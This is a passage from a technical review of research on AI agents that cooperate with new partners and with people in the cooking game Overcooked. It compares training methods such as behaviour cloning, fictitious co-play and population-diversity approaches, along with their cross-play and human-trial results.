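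The designers intended this contrast, but the measure is questionable. An agent chooses its actions using only its own observations and history, so an exact calculation would always give zero, and the positive results must come from approximations. Tessera and colleagues also found that memory brought no significant improvement in any of the 16 kitchens. They found none in Hanabi either, where past hints plainly matter, so the result probably reflects the limits of the learning methods more than the demands of the games.

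### Results on the new layouts

Gessler and colleagues tested four training methods on the six layouts, with ten agents for each. Their version of other-play swapped the two recipe ingredients at random in each agent's view. Fictitious co-play trained each agent with a population of self-play agents saved at different stages of learning. Each table entry gives the average self-play score, then the average cross-play score.

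| Layout | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
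| Demo Cook Wide | about 180 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

Self-play agents had learned private codes, such as signalling by placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With unfamiliar partners, they often stopped working or repeatedly delivered the wrong soup. Results varied greatly between pairs. In Grounded Coordination Simple, the cross-play score averaged −55 with a standard deviation of 124, as one would expect if some pairs happened to share a code and others took each other's signals to mean the opposite.

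State augmentation helped much less here than in the original kitchens. Its cross-play scores stayed below zero in all four layouts where the cooks need a code or a button. A cook cannot learn what an unfamiliar partner means by putting an onion on the counter just by practising from more positions.

The exception is Demo Cook Simple, where state augmentation raised the cross-play average from 36 to 112. This fits Gessler and colleagues' distinction well, because an ingredient in the pot has an obvious meaning and a cook mainly needs practice responding to it, as Bob does in the Button Game.

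Other-play removed most of the large losses, but its cross-play scores in the grounded and test-time layouts were all between −11 and 4, about what a team would earn by doing nothing. In principle, agents that cannot rely on ingredient names should learn to press the button, but these agents did not do so well enough to benefit. Swapping the ingredients also does not affect other arbitrary choices, such as which counter to use for a signal.

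Fictitious co-play was the only method with a positive cross-play average in every layout, and its average was the highest in all four grounded and test-time layouts. But its agents were weak overall, averaging 22 points with their own copies in Demo Cook Simple. Gessler and colleagues suggest that the populations, built from eight self-play agents each, may have been too small. They also note that an agent trained only with other partners is unfamiliar with playing alongside its own copy.

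### Later scores and unsolved layouts

Demo Cook Simple, one of the six layouts, now looks considerably easier than it did in the original tests. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) trained 12 agents per method on it in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*. In cross-play, other-play averaged 117, compared with 47 in the original tests, and ordinary self-play averaged 104, compared with 36.

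Benintendi and colleagues attribute the improvement in other-play to a change in what the agents see. Gessler and colleagues had placed each cook's limited view in its true position on a map of the whole kitchen, with the unseen squares blank, so agents could form habits tied to particular squares. Benintendi and colleagues centred the view on the cook and removed the rest of the map, which made such habits harder to learn. The gain also suggests that cross-play scores depend heavily on set-up details that have little to do with the training method.

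The paper's own method, MATE, averaged 132 in cross-play and 143 in self-play. It builds on other-play and gives each agent a map of what its partner's network was attending to one step earlier, limited to squares the agent can see. Training rewards an agent for attending to the objects its partner will attend to next. In Demo Cook Simple, this can direct the uninformed cook towards the ingredient its partner is carrying to the pot.

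MATE's advantage over other methods is uncertain. High-entropy training reached 125 in cross-play, and the margins of error are wide enough that MATE may not be better than high-entropy training or other-play. MATE also gives agents access to part of their partner's internal processing, which an unfamiliar partner of a different design might not provide. The best self-play average in the same experiments was 209, so cross-play scores still have room to improve.

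Other recent work has not tested the harder layouts. Kang and colleagues used only the original kitchens, and *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* used an OvercookedV2 version of Asymmetric Advantages with a recipe indicator in the middle. The best published cross-play averages for the other five layouts therefore appear to be the 2025 results: 62 in Demo Cook Wide, 46 and 6 in the two grounded layouts, and 6 and 23 in the two test-time layouts. The higher test-time average, 23 points, is only slightly more than the value of one soup.

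Off-belief learning is an obvious candidate for the grounded layouts, because its agents learn to give up some reward to remove the wall in the Cat and Dog game. Gessler and colleagues expected it to do well there but did not test it. They expected it to struggle in the test-time layouts, which have no grounded way to communicate the recipe, and they think success there will require new methods that let agents adapt to a partner during the game.

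## Overcooked agents trained on human play

Cross-play tests pair programs with other programs, but Carroll and colleagues built their version of Overcooked to study play with people. They expected self-play agents to do badly with human partners, and thought an agent would do better if it had practised with even a crude imitation of a person. Later studies followed their procedure of recording people playing together, training programs to imitate them, and using the imitations as partners in training and tests.

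### Cloning human players

Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play games of about 1,200 timesteps. After discarding games that ended early or had very low scores, they had 12 games for Forced Coordination and between 15 and 17 for each of the other kitchens.

Behaviour cloning turns such recordings into a policy. Each timestep gives one example for each player, made up of the situation s and the action a that the player chose. A neural network learns to predict the action by maximising

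Σ log π(a | s)

over all the examples. Suppose that people in a certain situation went for a dish seven times out of ten and for an onion three times. The best prediction is then 0.7 for the dish and 0.3 for the onion, and the clone acts with those probabilities. To help the network generalise from so few games, Carroll and colleagues described each situation with 64 hand-chosen numbers, such as the player's position relative to the partner, the nearest onion and the nearest empty pot.

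The researchers split each kitchen's games at random into two groups and trained a separate model on each. One model, the training clone, is the agent's practice partner. The other, the test proxy, stands in for an unfamiliar person, so an agent gets no credit for learning quirks that only its practice partner has. They trained five versions of each model and picked one pair by hand so that the test proxy scored slightly higher than the training clone. In the first three kitchens, most of the models scored about as well when paired with copies of themselves as an average person does with another person. They did considerably worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

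### Training with a clone

An agent that practises with a clone can treat it as part of the kitchen. If the agent chooses action a and the clone chooses action b, the probability of the next state is

T_clone(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_clone(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b).

This turns the two-player game into a problem with one decision-maker, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can look for the best response to the clone. Agents trained with a competent clone from the start often never learned to cook, because the clone earned the points without them. Carroll and colleagues therefore began with self-play in four of the kitchens and gradually switched to the clone. In Forced Coordination, they used the clone from the start because neither player can score alone.

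They compared the resulting agent, called the human-aware learner here, with several others.

| Agent | Partner it practises with or plans for |
|---|---|
| Self-play | copies of itself |
| Population-based training | a group of three learners, in which altered copies of the best replace the worst |
| Joint planner | a partner who follows the best plan for the team |
| Imitation | none, because the training clone itself plays |
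| Human-aware learner | the training clone |
| Human-aware planner | the training clone, always taking its most probable action |
| Gold standard | the test proxy itself |

The joint planner plans both players' moves, makes its own first move, and plans again after seeing what the partner did.

### Results with the test proxy

Self-play and population-based agents scored very well with the partners they had trained with, but struggled even to match the imitation agent when paired with the test proxy. The human-aware learner did much better with the proxy than either and came closer to the gold standard. Scores are averages over 100 games of 400 timesteps for each pairing, with five training seeds for each learning method.

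Part of the drop from self-play scores was unavoidable, because the proxy plays worse than a trained agent. Even the gold standard, which had practised with the proxy itself, scored lower with it than self-play agents scored together. The gap from the gold standard is therefore a better measure of poor coordination than the drop from self-play. The human-aware learner still fell short of the gold standard because it had practised with the clone, which plays slightly differently from the proxy. Its shortfall would probably be larger with real people, since the clone and the proxy are more like each other than like a person.

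In the two kitchens where planning was practical, the joint planner did better with its own copy than the self-play learners did with theirs, but with the proxy it fell far below the gold standard. Much of this loss seemed to come from the planner expecting the proxy to move efficiently, when people play much more slowly. A planner that knew the proxy's exact policy did well, but the human-aware planner knew only the training clone's policy and often got stuck with the proxy. Each player always chose the same action in a given situation, so the pair could repeat a fruitless loop until the game ended. An approximate model of the partner helped the learner but not the planner.

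### The trial with people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people and paired each with one type of agent: self-play, population-based or human-aware. Everyone played the five kitchens in the same order. Teams with the human-aware agent scored highest in three kitchens and about matched the better of the other two types in the remaining two. The overall difference between agents was statistically significant (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), as were the human-aware agent's advantages over self-play (p = .01) and population-based training (p < .01). In some kitchens, people scored higher with the human-aware agent than pairs of people had scored together.

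The advantage was smaller than in simulation, and the evidence for it is weaker than the p-values suggest. One reviewer of the paper by Carroll and colleagues noted that the error bars overlapped in all but two kitchens. The degrees of freedom also imply that the test treated games as independent observations, although each person played several.

The researchers had also left out 41 games, mostly because the people in them seemed to be testing the agent's limits, such as by getting in its way. With those games included, the overall result was F(2,250) = 4.10. The paper reports p < .01, but this F value corresponds to a p of about .02. The advantage over population-based training remained significant, while the advantage over self-play narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = .06).

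### Leading, following and getting in the way

Carroll and colleagues watched the games and speculated about what had gone wrong. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot, whereas people use both. An agent would wait for the person to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person was busy filling the bottom one. The human-aware learner used whichever pot suited the situation.

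In Coordination Ring, self-play and population-based agents usually played as if both players would go round in a particular direction during each part of the task. If a person came the other way, the agent kept colliding with them until the person gave way. The human-aware learner stuck to the shorter route when carrying a dish to a finished soup, but tended to adapt to the person's choice of direction when carrying onions.

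People also learned to work around rigid agents. In Cramped Room, an agent holding a soup always went right and then down to the serving area, even when a person stood in the top right corner and going down first would have avoided them. People noticed this and kept out of the corner, which the test proxy could not learn to do. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is why the self-play agents did relatively better with people than with the proxy. People had less need to work around the human-aware learner, which had never practised with a partner who adapts.

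In the Overcooked experiments of *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved from game to game, while teams of one person and one AI agent stayed at about the same level. People with an AI partner tended to adjust by delivering the soups themselves rather than filling the pots, but this had no visible effect on the team's score.

### Human habits or wider practice

The human-aware learner may have done well because clones act more randomly than self-play agents and so lead a partner into a wider range of situations, more than because the clones imitated people. Carroll and colleagues raise this possibility but think it unlikely, because population-based training should also make agents more robust, yet those agents failed in much the same way. This is weak evidence, since the population had only three members, which trained together and could have developed the same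 habits.

Their planning result is more persuasive because a planner works out what to do from whatever position it is in, so unfamiliar positions should not make it fail. The joint planner still did badly with the proxy, which indicates that wrong expectations about a partner are enough to cause failure. But this test covered only two kitchens and does not establish how much of the learned agents' poor performance had the same cause.

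The state-augmentation experiment suggests the opposite, since practice from more positions closed much of the cross-play gap without human data. However, its test partners were other self-play agents, which are not as slow as people and do not make the same mistakes. Gessler and colleagues also saw the human-aware learner, among other agents, stall when a person left plates on several counters, so practising with a clone had evidently not prepared it for everything a person might do.

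Albatross gives some support to both explanations. In *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2024) trained it without human data, using artificial partners that make mistakes at different rates. A partner chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(τu(a)), where u(a) is the action's expected value. At τ = 0 the partner plays at random, and at τ = 10 it nearly always takes the best action. Albatross learns a response to each value of τ and estimates its partner's τ during the game, usually within 10 to 30 timesteps. If the estimate indicates a competent partner, Albatross leaves a finished soup for the partner to deliver and starts the next one. Otherwise it delivers the soup itself.

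With a cloned human, Albatross scored 37.6 per cent more on average than PECAN, the previous best method, which trains with a varied population. Practice with imperfect partners can thus help even when they are not modelled on people. But when Mahlau and colleagues fixed the estimate of τ far too high, so that Albatross mistook weak partners for strong ones, its score fell sharply in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, even though it had practised with weak partners. Wider practice and accurate expectations both seem to matter, but these experiments do not show which matters more with people. Mahlau and colleagues did not compare Albatross with an agent trained on human data.

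### What a clone leaves out

Each of Carroll and colleagues' clones learned from only six to nine games. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) used the same procedure with more data, 28 to 31 games for each of four new kitchens. More games help only with the situations that people reach. If a clone makes a mistake that people rarely make, it can reach a position that no recording covers and then act unpredictably. An agent training with the clone may also learn to exploit such flaws, which doesn't help it play with a real person. Carroll and colleagues suggest recording people playing with the newly trained agent, retraining the clone on those games, and repeating this.

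Their clones also have no memory, and each one imitates a mix of several people. Suppose half the players in Coordination Ring always go clockwise and half always go anticlockwise. In a position where both groups face the same choice, a perfect clone picks each direction half the time. It may then change direction at the next such position, which none of the real players would do.

Mahlau and colleagues found that "do nothing" makes up 58 per cent of the recorded human actions, perhaps because the timesteps were too short for people to react, and that the clones therefore stand still most of the time. Carroll and colleagues had added a rule that makes a clone take a random action after three timesteps in the same place. PECAN kept that rule and also prevented the clone from choosing to stand still. Two papers that report scores with "the human proxy" may therefore have used partners that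 behave quite differently. The game itself has also changed, and a later version lets players start cooking before the pot is full, which produces a worthless soup.

Researchers still test agents with cloned proxies, but some now test them with people as well. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used both cloned proxies and 73 human participants.

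One way to improve a clone is to give it something like an intention that lasts for more than one move. In *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026) used a vision-language model to describe, from recordings of human play, the thinking that might distinguish one player's behaviour from another's. A second network learned to generate numerical versions of these descriptions from recent play. The imitator, MIMIC, chooses its actions using the current situation and one of these numerical descriptions, which it updates at intervals.

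In Cramped Room, MIMIC averaged 151.8 points when paired with a human proxy, compared with 115.8 for an ordinary clone with the same kind of network. In Asymmetric Advantages, the scores were 227.6 and 215.8. MIMIC was therefore a more useful teammate for the proxy, but its higher scores do not make it a more faithful imitation of human players, who also waste time and make mistakes. The scores also do not show whether an agent that practised with MIMIC would do better with people.

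### Training with partners that adapt

Even a faithful clone like this would not learn an agent's habits the way people did in Cramped Room. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) trained agents with partners that do adjust. In their version of Overcooked, a team can prepare any of three dishes, each needing one ingredient from each side of the kitchen. The players cannot discuss which to make, but they play five short episodes in a row and can learn from the earlier ones.

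NestRL trains agents in levels, like the k-level method in Hanabi. Level-0 players are hand-written, and each always makes the same dish. A level-1 agent trains with several of them, so it has to work out which dish its partner is making and help make it. The level-2 agent then trains with a set of level-1 agents, all of which adjust to what it does. The lower level stays fixed while the upper one learns, so the two cannot develop conventions that only they share. Agents that instead learned at the same time as their partners succeeded in every episode with those partners, but in only 18.75 per cent of episodes with unfamiliar ones.

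Biswas and colleagues also applied nested training to five existing methods for adapting to partners. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes with new level-1 partners. In the usual training, agents met only level-0 players.

| Learning method | Usual training | Nested training |
|---|---|---|
| NestRL's own network | 63 | 82 |
| PACE | 56 | 83 |
| Generalist | 53 | 87 |
| LIAM | 50 | 70 |
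| LIAMx | 35 | 92 |
| LILI | 44 | 68 |

Every method improved, so the gain does not depend on one network design. But some improvement was to be expected, because the nested agents had practised with the same kind of partners they were tested with.

The agents also learned to lead and follow without being told to. Level-1 agents waited, committing to a dish after their level-0 partner in 85.5 per cent of episodes. The level-2 agent learned to lead partners that wait, committing first in 79.6 per cent of episodes, and its partner usually took up the same dish.

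A harder version had six dishes, and each partner could make only some of them. The level-2 agent would pick up one ingredient, hold it and see how the partner responded. If the partner could not make a matching dish, the agent switched in 61 per cent of episodes. Only 21 per cent of those episodes succeeded, but none did when it failed to switch. Overall, the agent succeeded in 77 per cent of episodes, compared with 41 per cent for the best of the other methods with their usual training. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) trains agents to probe, lead and follow in a similar way.

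Biswas and colleagues then had 25 people play ten episodes with NestRL and ten with PACE. The teams completed a dish in 79.6 per cent of episodes with NestRL and 52.0 per cent with PACE (p = .024). Success rose over the five episodes of a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE, and people rated NestRL as more adaptive. With artificial partners, the two methods had achieved similar success rates of 82 and 56 per cent, so in this task those results were a reasonable guide to results with people.

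The trial was small and compared only two agents, in a game where the main problem is agreeing on a dish. NestRL also used no recordings of people, and its partners are not modelled on anyone. They do adapt, unlike Carroll and colleagues' clones of human players. Biswas and colleagues plan to base future training partners on human behaviour.

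## Overcooked agents trained with many partners and many kitchens

An agent can also prepare for people by practising with many artificial partners, none of them modelled on a person. The hope is that a real player will resemble at least one of these partners, or will do little that the agent has not met before. Designers first train a partner population P, a set of agents with different habits or levels of skill. They then train one more agent to maximise

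E_ρ∼P[ J(π, ρ) ],

its average score with a partner ρ drawn from P. The resulting policy π is a best response to the population as a whole.

The agent starts each game without knowing which partner it has drawn. Suppose half the partners in Coordination Ring go clockwise and half anticlockwise. An agent that always goes clockwise gets in its partner's way in half of its games, so it scores more if it watches which way the partner sets off and does the same. Self-play does not reward this, because the partner is a copy of the agent and always goes the expected way.

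### Fictitious co-play

The simplest version of the idea is fictitious co-play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. Training starts with 32 agents that learn by self-play in separate runs and differ only in their random seeds. Each run lasts a billion steps, and the program saves a copy of the agent every 10 million. It keeps three copies from each run, for a total of 96 partners: the untrained agent, the one whose score is closest to half the final score, and the finished agent. Different seeds can lead to different conventions, and the early copies stand in for beginners and average players. These copies require no extra training because they are saved during the original runs.

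The 96 partners then stop learning, so a new agent that plays with them has to do all the adjusting. It plays each game with one partner, drawn at random. Its network has a memory, so it can take into account what the partner has done so far.

To find out which kind of variety mattered, Strouse and colleagues also trained agents without the early copies, some with partners drawn from four different network designs. They tested all the agents in their own version of the five original kitchens, which serves tomato soup. The table gives the average number of soups per game of 540 steps.

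| Test partner | Fictitious co-play | Finished partners only | Finished partners, four network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Training with the early copies more than doubled the agent's score with the human proxy. Much of the method's success may therefore come from practice with partners who contribute little, which would help because people recorded playing the game often stand still. The number of runs mattered less. The agent averaged 8.4 soups with the proxy after training with partners from four runs, 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128.

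The trial with people took place online, with 114 participants recruited through Prolific. Each participant played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, each of the four with a different type of agent. The three comparison agents were a self-play agent, an agent from a population of 32 that had learned together, and an agent trained with a clone of human players. After every second game, participants compared their last two partners.

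Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with any of the three alternatives (p < .001 for each). People also preferred it to all three, though their preference over the agent trained with a clone was narrow (p = .047). It used the two pots about equally, as people did, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one, a pattern Carroll and colleagues had noticed.

The comparison with the clone was uneven because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen, less than half as many as Carroll and colleagues had.

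### Random variety and real differences

Fictitious co-play leaves it to chance whether separate runs learn different habits. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, reward variety directly. Their method, MEP, trains five agents by self-play and adds to their reward a bonus of α Ent(π̄), where

π̄(a | s) = (1/n) Σᵢ πᵢ(a | s)

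is the average policy of the n agents and Ent is the entropy from the Hanabi experiments on randomness. If two agents both always turn left, the average policy has an entropy of zero. If one always turns left and the other always turns right, the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The entropy is also ln 2 if both agents toss a coin at every turn, so the bonus is the same for a population with two firm habits as for one with none. With the two largest bonuses Zhao and colleagues tried, the population in Counter Circuit reached an entropy of 1.791, almost exactly the value for choosing evenly among all six actions. Five agents that never choose at random can reach at most ln 5, about 1.61, so some of that variety must have been random behaviour.

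Zhang and colleagues later used a measure that removes this effect by subtracting the agents' own randomness:

D = Ent(π̄) − (1/n) Σᵢ Ent(πᵢ).

D averaged 0.309 across the five kitchens for partners from fictitious co-play and 0.336 for partners from MEP, so the entropy bonus added little variety. In Forced Coordination, the MEP population was the less varied of the two, and two of its eight members were nearly identical.

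MEP also changes how often the final agent trains with each partner. An agent that maximises its average score may score well with easy partners and neglect the hard ones. MEP ranks the partners from 1 for the easiest to n for the hardest and draws each with a probability proportional to its rank raised to a power β. With three partners and β = 2, the hardest appears in 9 of every 14 games on average and the easiest in 1.

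In a trial on Mechanical Turk, MEP agents averaged a higher score across the five kitchens than fictitious co-play agents, and scored about as well as pairs of people. But the fictitious co-play population came from ten runs, fewer than the 32 that Strouse and colleagues recommend. Zhao and colleagues also took the scores for self-play agents from Carroll and colleagues' trial two years earlier, which used different recruits.

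### Incompatible partners and saboteurs

Cross-play gives a stricter test of whether two partners differ. Two cooks may walk round a counter on opposite sides and still work perfectly well with each other's partners, in which case practising with both teaches an agent little about conventions. Two methods therefore look for partners that cannot work together: LIPO, from Charakorn and colleagues (2023), and CoMeDi, from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023). As *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* explains, both look for agents with high self-play scores and low cross-play scores. In simplified form, an agent π in a population with another agent ρ maximises

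SP(π) − w XP(π, ρ),

where the weight w sets the importance of being incompatible.

This objective has an easy but useless solution. Suppose an agent starts every game with two steps to the left. If its partner does the same, they cook normally. If not, the agent blocks the pot until time runs out. Its self-play score is high and its cross-play score is close to zero, even though it may cook the same way as every other agent. This kind of opening is called a handshake. An agent that trains with such partners learns at best their handshakes, which no person will use.

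CoMeDi discourages sabotage with mixed-play, which puts agents into positions that arose partly through play with an incompatible partner, then rewards them for playing well with their own copy from there. An agent can no longer safely treat a missing handshake as a cue for sabotage, because it now also sees this in games where it needs to score. CoMeDi also trains its agents one at a time, keeping the earlier ones fixed, which is more stable than training them all together as LIPO does.

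A population of honest but incompatible partners can still miss some ways of coordinating. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) gives an example in which players have to meet in one of four corners. A good set of training partners would include one for each corner. LIPO's objective gives that set a value of 36 − 48w, where w is the weight on cross-play. It gives 40 − 40w to a set with two partners for each of two corners and none for the others. The incomplete set scores higher in self-play and lower in cross-play, so its value is higher whatever the weight. An agent trained with the incomplete set never learns to go to the other two corners.

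CoMeDi had a similar problem in Multi-strategy Counter, a version of Counter Circuit in which teams can make onion soup or tomato soup. If one cook wants onion and the other tomato, they can spoil a pot beyond recovery. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that CoMeDi produced no partner that used tomatoes. They explain that the method avoids having both kinds of partner in one population when mixing them leads to a state the team can't recover from. An agent trained with these partners would have no experience of working with a person who wanted tomato soup.

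### Generated partners

Liang and colleagues' own method, GAMMA, turns a limited population into an unlimited supply of partners. Members of an existing population first play about 100,000 games in every combination. One network, the encoder, then compresses the record of a game into 16 numbers, z, that describe how a player behaved. Another, the decoder, predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far. The two networks learn together by maximising

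E[ Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, τₜ) ] − β KL( q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I) ),

where τ is the whole game and τₜ the part before the action aₜ. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second is a penalty that keeps the encoder's descriptions q(z | τ) close to a standard bell curve, so that numbers drawn from that curve correspond to plausible players.

To train the final agent, the program draws a new z for each game and lets the decoder play the partner. A z between those of two original partners produces a player that mixes their habits. The encoder can also process recordings of people playing. In a version called GAMMA-HA, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder on a small number of human games and drew z from near the human average.

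Eighty people recruited on Prolific played one-minute games with nine types of agent in Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. In the table, "direct" means the agent practised with the original partners.

| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, GAMMA | Multi-strategy, direct | Multi-strategy, GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
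| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human recordings | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |

GAMMA scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. Six of those gains were statistically significant, but the gain for MEP in Counter Circuit was not (p = .64). The CoMeDi scores in Multi-strategy Counter show that the method cannot make up for a poor population. GAMMA-HA, which combined the MEP population with human games, had the highest averages, 91.1 and 93.1, but in Multi-strategy Counter it was not significantly better than an agent trained with an ordinary human clone (p = .43).

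These results reverse one of Strouse and colleagues' findings. With people, the agent trained with a human clone scored about twice as much as the fictitious co-play agent in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues used more human games and eight self-play runs instead of 32, and both changes favoured the clone. Whether human data is worth collecting seems to depend on how much of it there is and on the size of the self-play population it is compared with. It may also depend on the kitchen, since human data was most useful where people could choose between recipes.

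### Choosing partners for a test

Trials with people are expensive, so researchers usually compare methods with artificial test partners first. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *ZSC-Eval* that the usual partners are poor choices, because human proxies do not fully imitate people and self-play agents may be too similar to the partners that some methods train with. *ZSC-Eval* proposes a three-step alternative.

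The method starts by producing candidates with different preferences. Each candidate receives the normal reward plus or minus a random amount for certain events, such as picking up an onion or putting a dish on a counter. Its partner receives only the normal reward and so learns an approximate best response to the candidate.

Next they choose a varied subset, judging the candidates by the responses they require. Two partners may look very different and still call for the same behaviour from a teammate, in which case testing with both adds little. For each best response, the program makes a list θ of how often each event occurs. It then looks for the subset with the largest determinant of the matrix

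Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ.

The determinant is zero if two of the lists are identical, and for lists of a given length it grows as they become less alike. The final set also includes less skilled versions of the chosen partners.

Finally, they divide an agent's score with each partner by the best response's score with the same partner. If an agent scores 80 with a weak partner and the best response scores 100, the agent gets 0.8. If it scores 120 with a strong partner and the best response scores 240, it gets 0.5. Average scores would not show that the agent fell further short of what was possible with the strong partner.

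Wang and colleagues then ranked five training methods by testing them with different kinds of partner, and compared these rankings with rankings from games with people. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings have the same order.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

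In Counter Circuit, the method that ranked first when tested with self-play agents came fourth with people, which is a reason for caution about earlier rankings based on such tests. The evidence that ZSC-Eval is better than human proxies is weaker, because the two gave identical rankings in Coordination Ring and the whole difference comes from five methods in one kitchen. One of the five, HSP, also trains with partners that have hidden preferences, so ZSC-Eval's test partners may resemble HSP's training partners.

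Two of the benchmark's kitchens, Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, barely separated the methods, and even self-play did well in them. The methods differed more in kitchens with several recipes, which were the only ones where larger populations clearly helped. All the methods came closer to the best response with moderate partners than with expert ones, which Wang and colleagues attribute to training populations with too few different kinds of expert.

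### Many kitchens

Each of these methods trains and tests its agents in the same kitchens. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked and know of only a handful that train agents across different kitchens. In one of these, Ruhdorfer and colleagues introduced the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge, a benchmark that tests agents with new partners in kitchens they have never seen. It uses unsupervised environment design, in which a program supplies the training levels.

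In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha, Carvalho and colleagues trained an agent only with copies of itself, but in a stream of generated kitchens with onions, pots and serving areas in different places. A memorised routine is useless in a new kitchen, so the agent has to learn more general ways of sharing the work. According to Zhang and colleagues, this was enough to make it an effective partner for people.

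Kang and colleagues included the method in their cross-play comparison, along with several of the population methods.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Fictitious co-play | MEP | GAMMA | Generated kitchens | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 83 | 74 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 143 | 142 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 205 | 182 | 219 | 256 |
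| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 43 | 129 | 81 | 160 |

Self-play in generated kitchens did better than ordinary self-play in all four kitchens, but it needed 3 billion training steps, compared with 30 million for most of the other methods. Kang and colleagues also list only five procedural environments for it in their settings, which may be less variety than its inventors intended.

Varying the kitchen does not remove every convention. Zhang and colleagues show this with a foraging game that has two goals, in which two players earn a reward only if both stand on the same one. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions coped well with new positions, but their scores fell with new partners. In Overcooked, agents trained in generated kitchens in separate runs also preferred different directions around Coordination Ring.

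Their own method, Cross Environment Co-Play, varies both the partners and the kitchens. It begins like fictitious co-play, except that the self-play agents train in generated kitchens. The partner population consists of six of these agents, each saved at an early, middle and late stage of training. The final agent then trains with these partners, again in generated kitchens.

Jha and colleagues had tried to combine the two kinds of variety, but their standard networks did not learn well from it. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the final agent an additional task, predicting the next state of the game. The prediction loss is

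L = E[ −log p(sₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ) ],

where aₜ is the agent's own action and zₜ is its network's summary of the game so far. The next state also depends on the partner's move, so the network can predict well only if its summary contains information about the partner. Training maximises the game score minus a multiple of L, and cross-play scores fell when Zhang and colleagues left the prediction task out.

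The summary zₜ reflected the partner's skill well enough that a simple classifier could use it to identify the partner as an early, middle or late copy, with accuracy that rose as the game went on. The agent's behaviour also varied with the partner's skill. In one position in Coordination Ring, the agent holds an onion, the top pot needs one more and the nearer pot on the right needs two. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to use the nearer pot, apparently leaving the next onion to the partner. With a weak one, it tends to go to the top pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

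Zhang and colleagues kept the five original kitchens out of training, but their agents still had a higher average cross-play score in them than agents trained separately for each kitchen with other methods. In another 100 generated kitchens that were also new, the agents trained for single kitchens failed, as one would expect. Cross Environment Co-Play also did better there than self-play in generated kitchens.

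The range of kitchens and the prediction task probably contributed more to this success than the variety of partners did. The new method's partners were slightly less varied than those of fictitious co-play and much less varied than CoMeDi's, averaging 0.299 on the measure D against CoMeDi's 0.429.

The trial with people used two of the original kitchens, Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. Each of the 73 participants from Prolific played in one kitchen. They played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in random order. The agents came from fictitious co-play, MEP, CoMeDi, self-play in generated kitchens, Cross Environment Co-Play, and PACE, which rewards an agent for identifying its partner. Teams with the Cross Environment Co-Play agent scored significantly higher on average than teams with any other agent. Participants also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating, and said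 it got in their way less.

State blocking gets some of the effect of varied kitchens without changing the kitchen. During training, Kang and colleagues subtract points from certain agents when they approach a chosen position, so these agents must find another way to cook. The final agent practises with these agents and with copies of itself. Blocking a position that every recipe requires, such as the place where players pick up dishes, would only produce helpless partners, so the program gradually stops choosing positions that lower the score too much. In Counter Circuit, the cross-play score was 168 with this safeguard and 119 without it.

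Forty people then played 35 one-minute games each, one with each of seven agents in each of the five original kitchens. State blocking had the highest average score in every kitchen, the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for teamwork. It had an advantage in preparation because Kang and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each kitchen.

### Comparing the trials with people

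The four most detailed trials differ in how much each person played and where.

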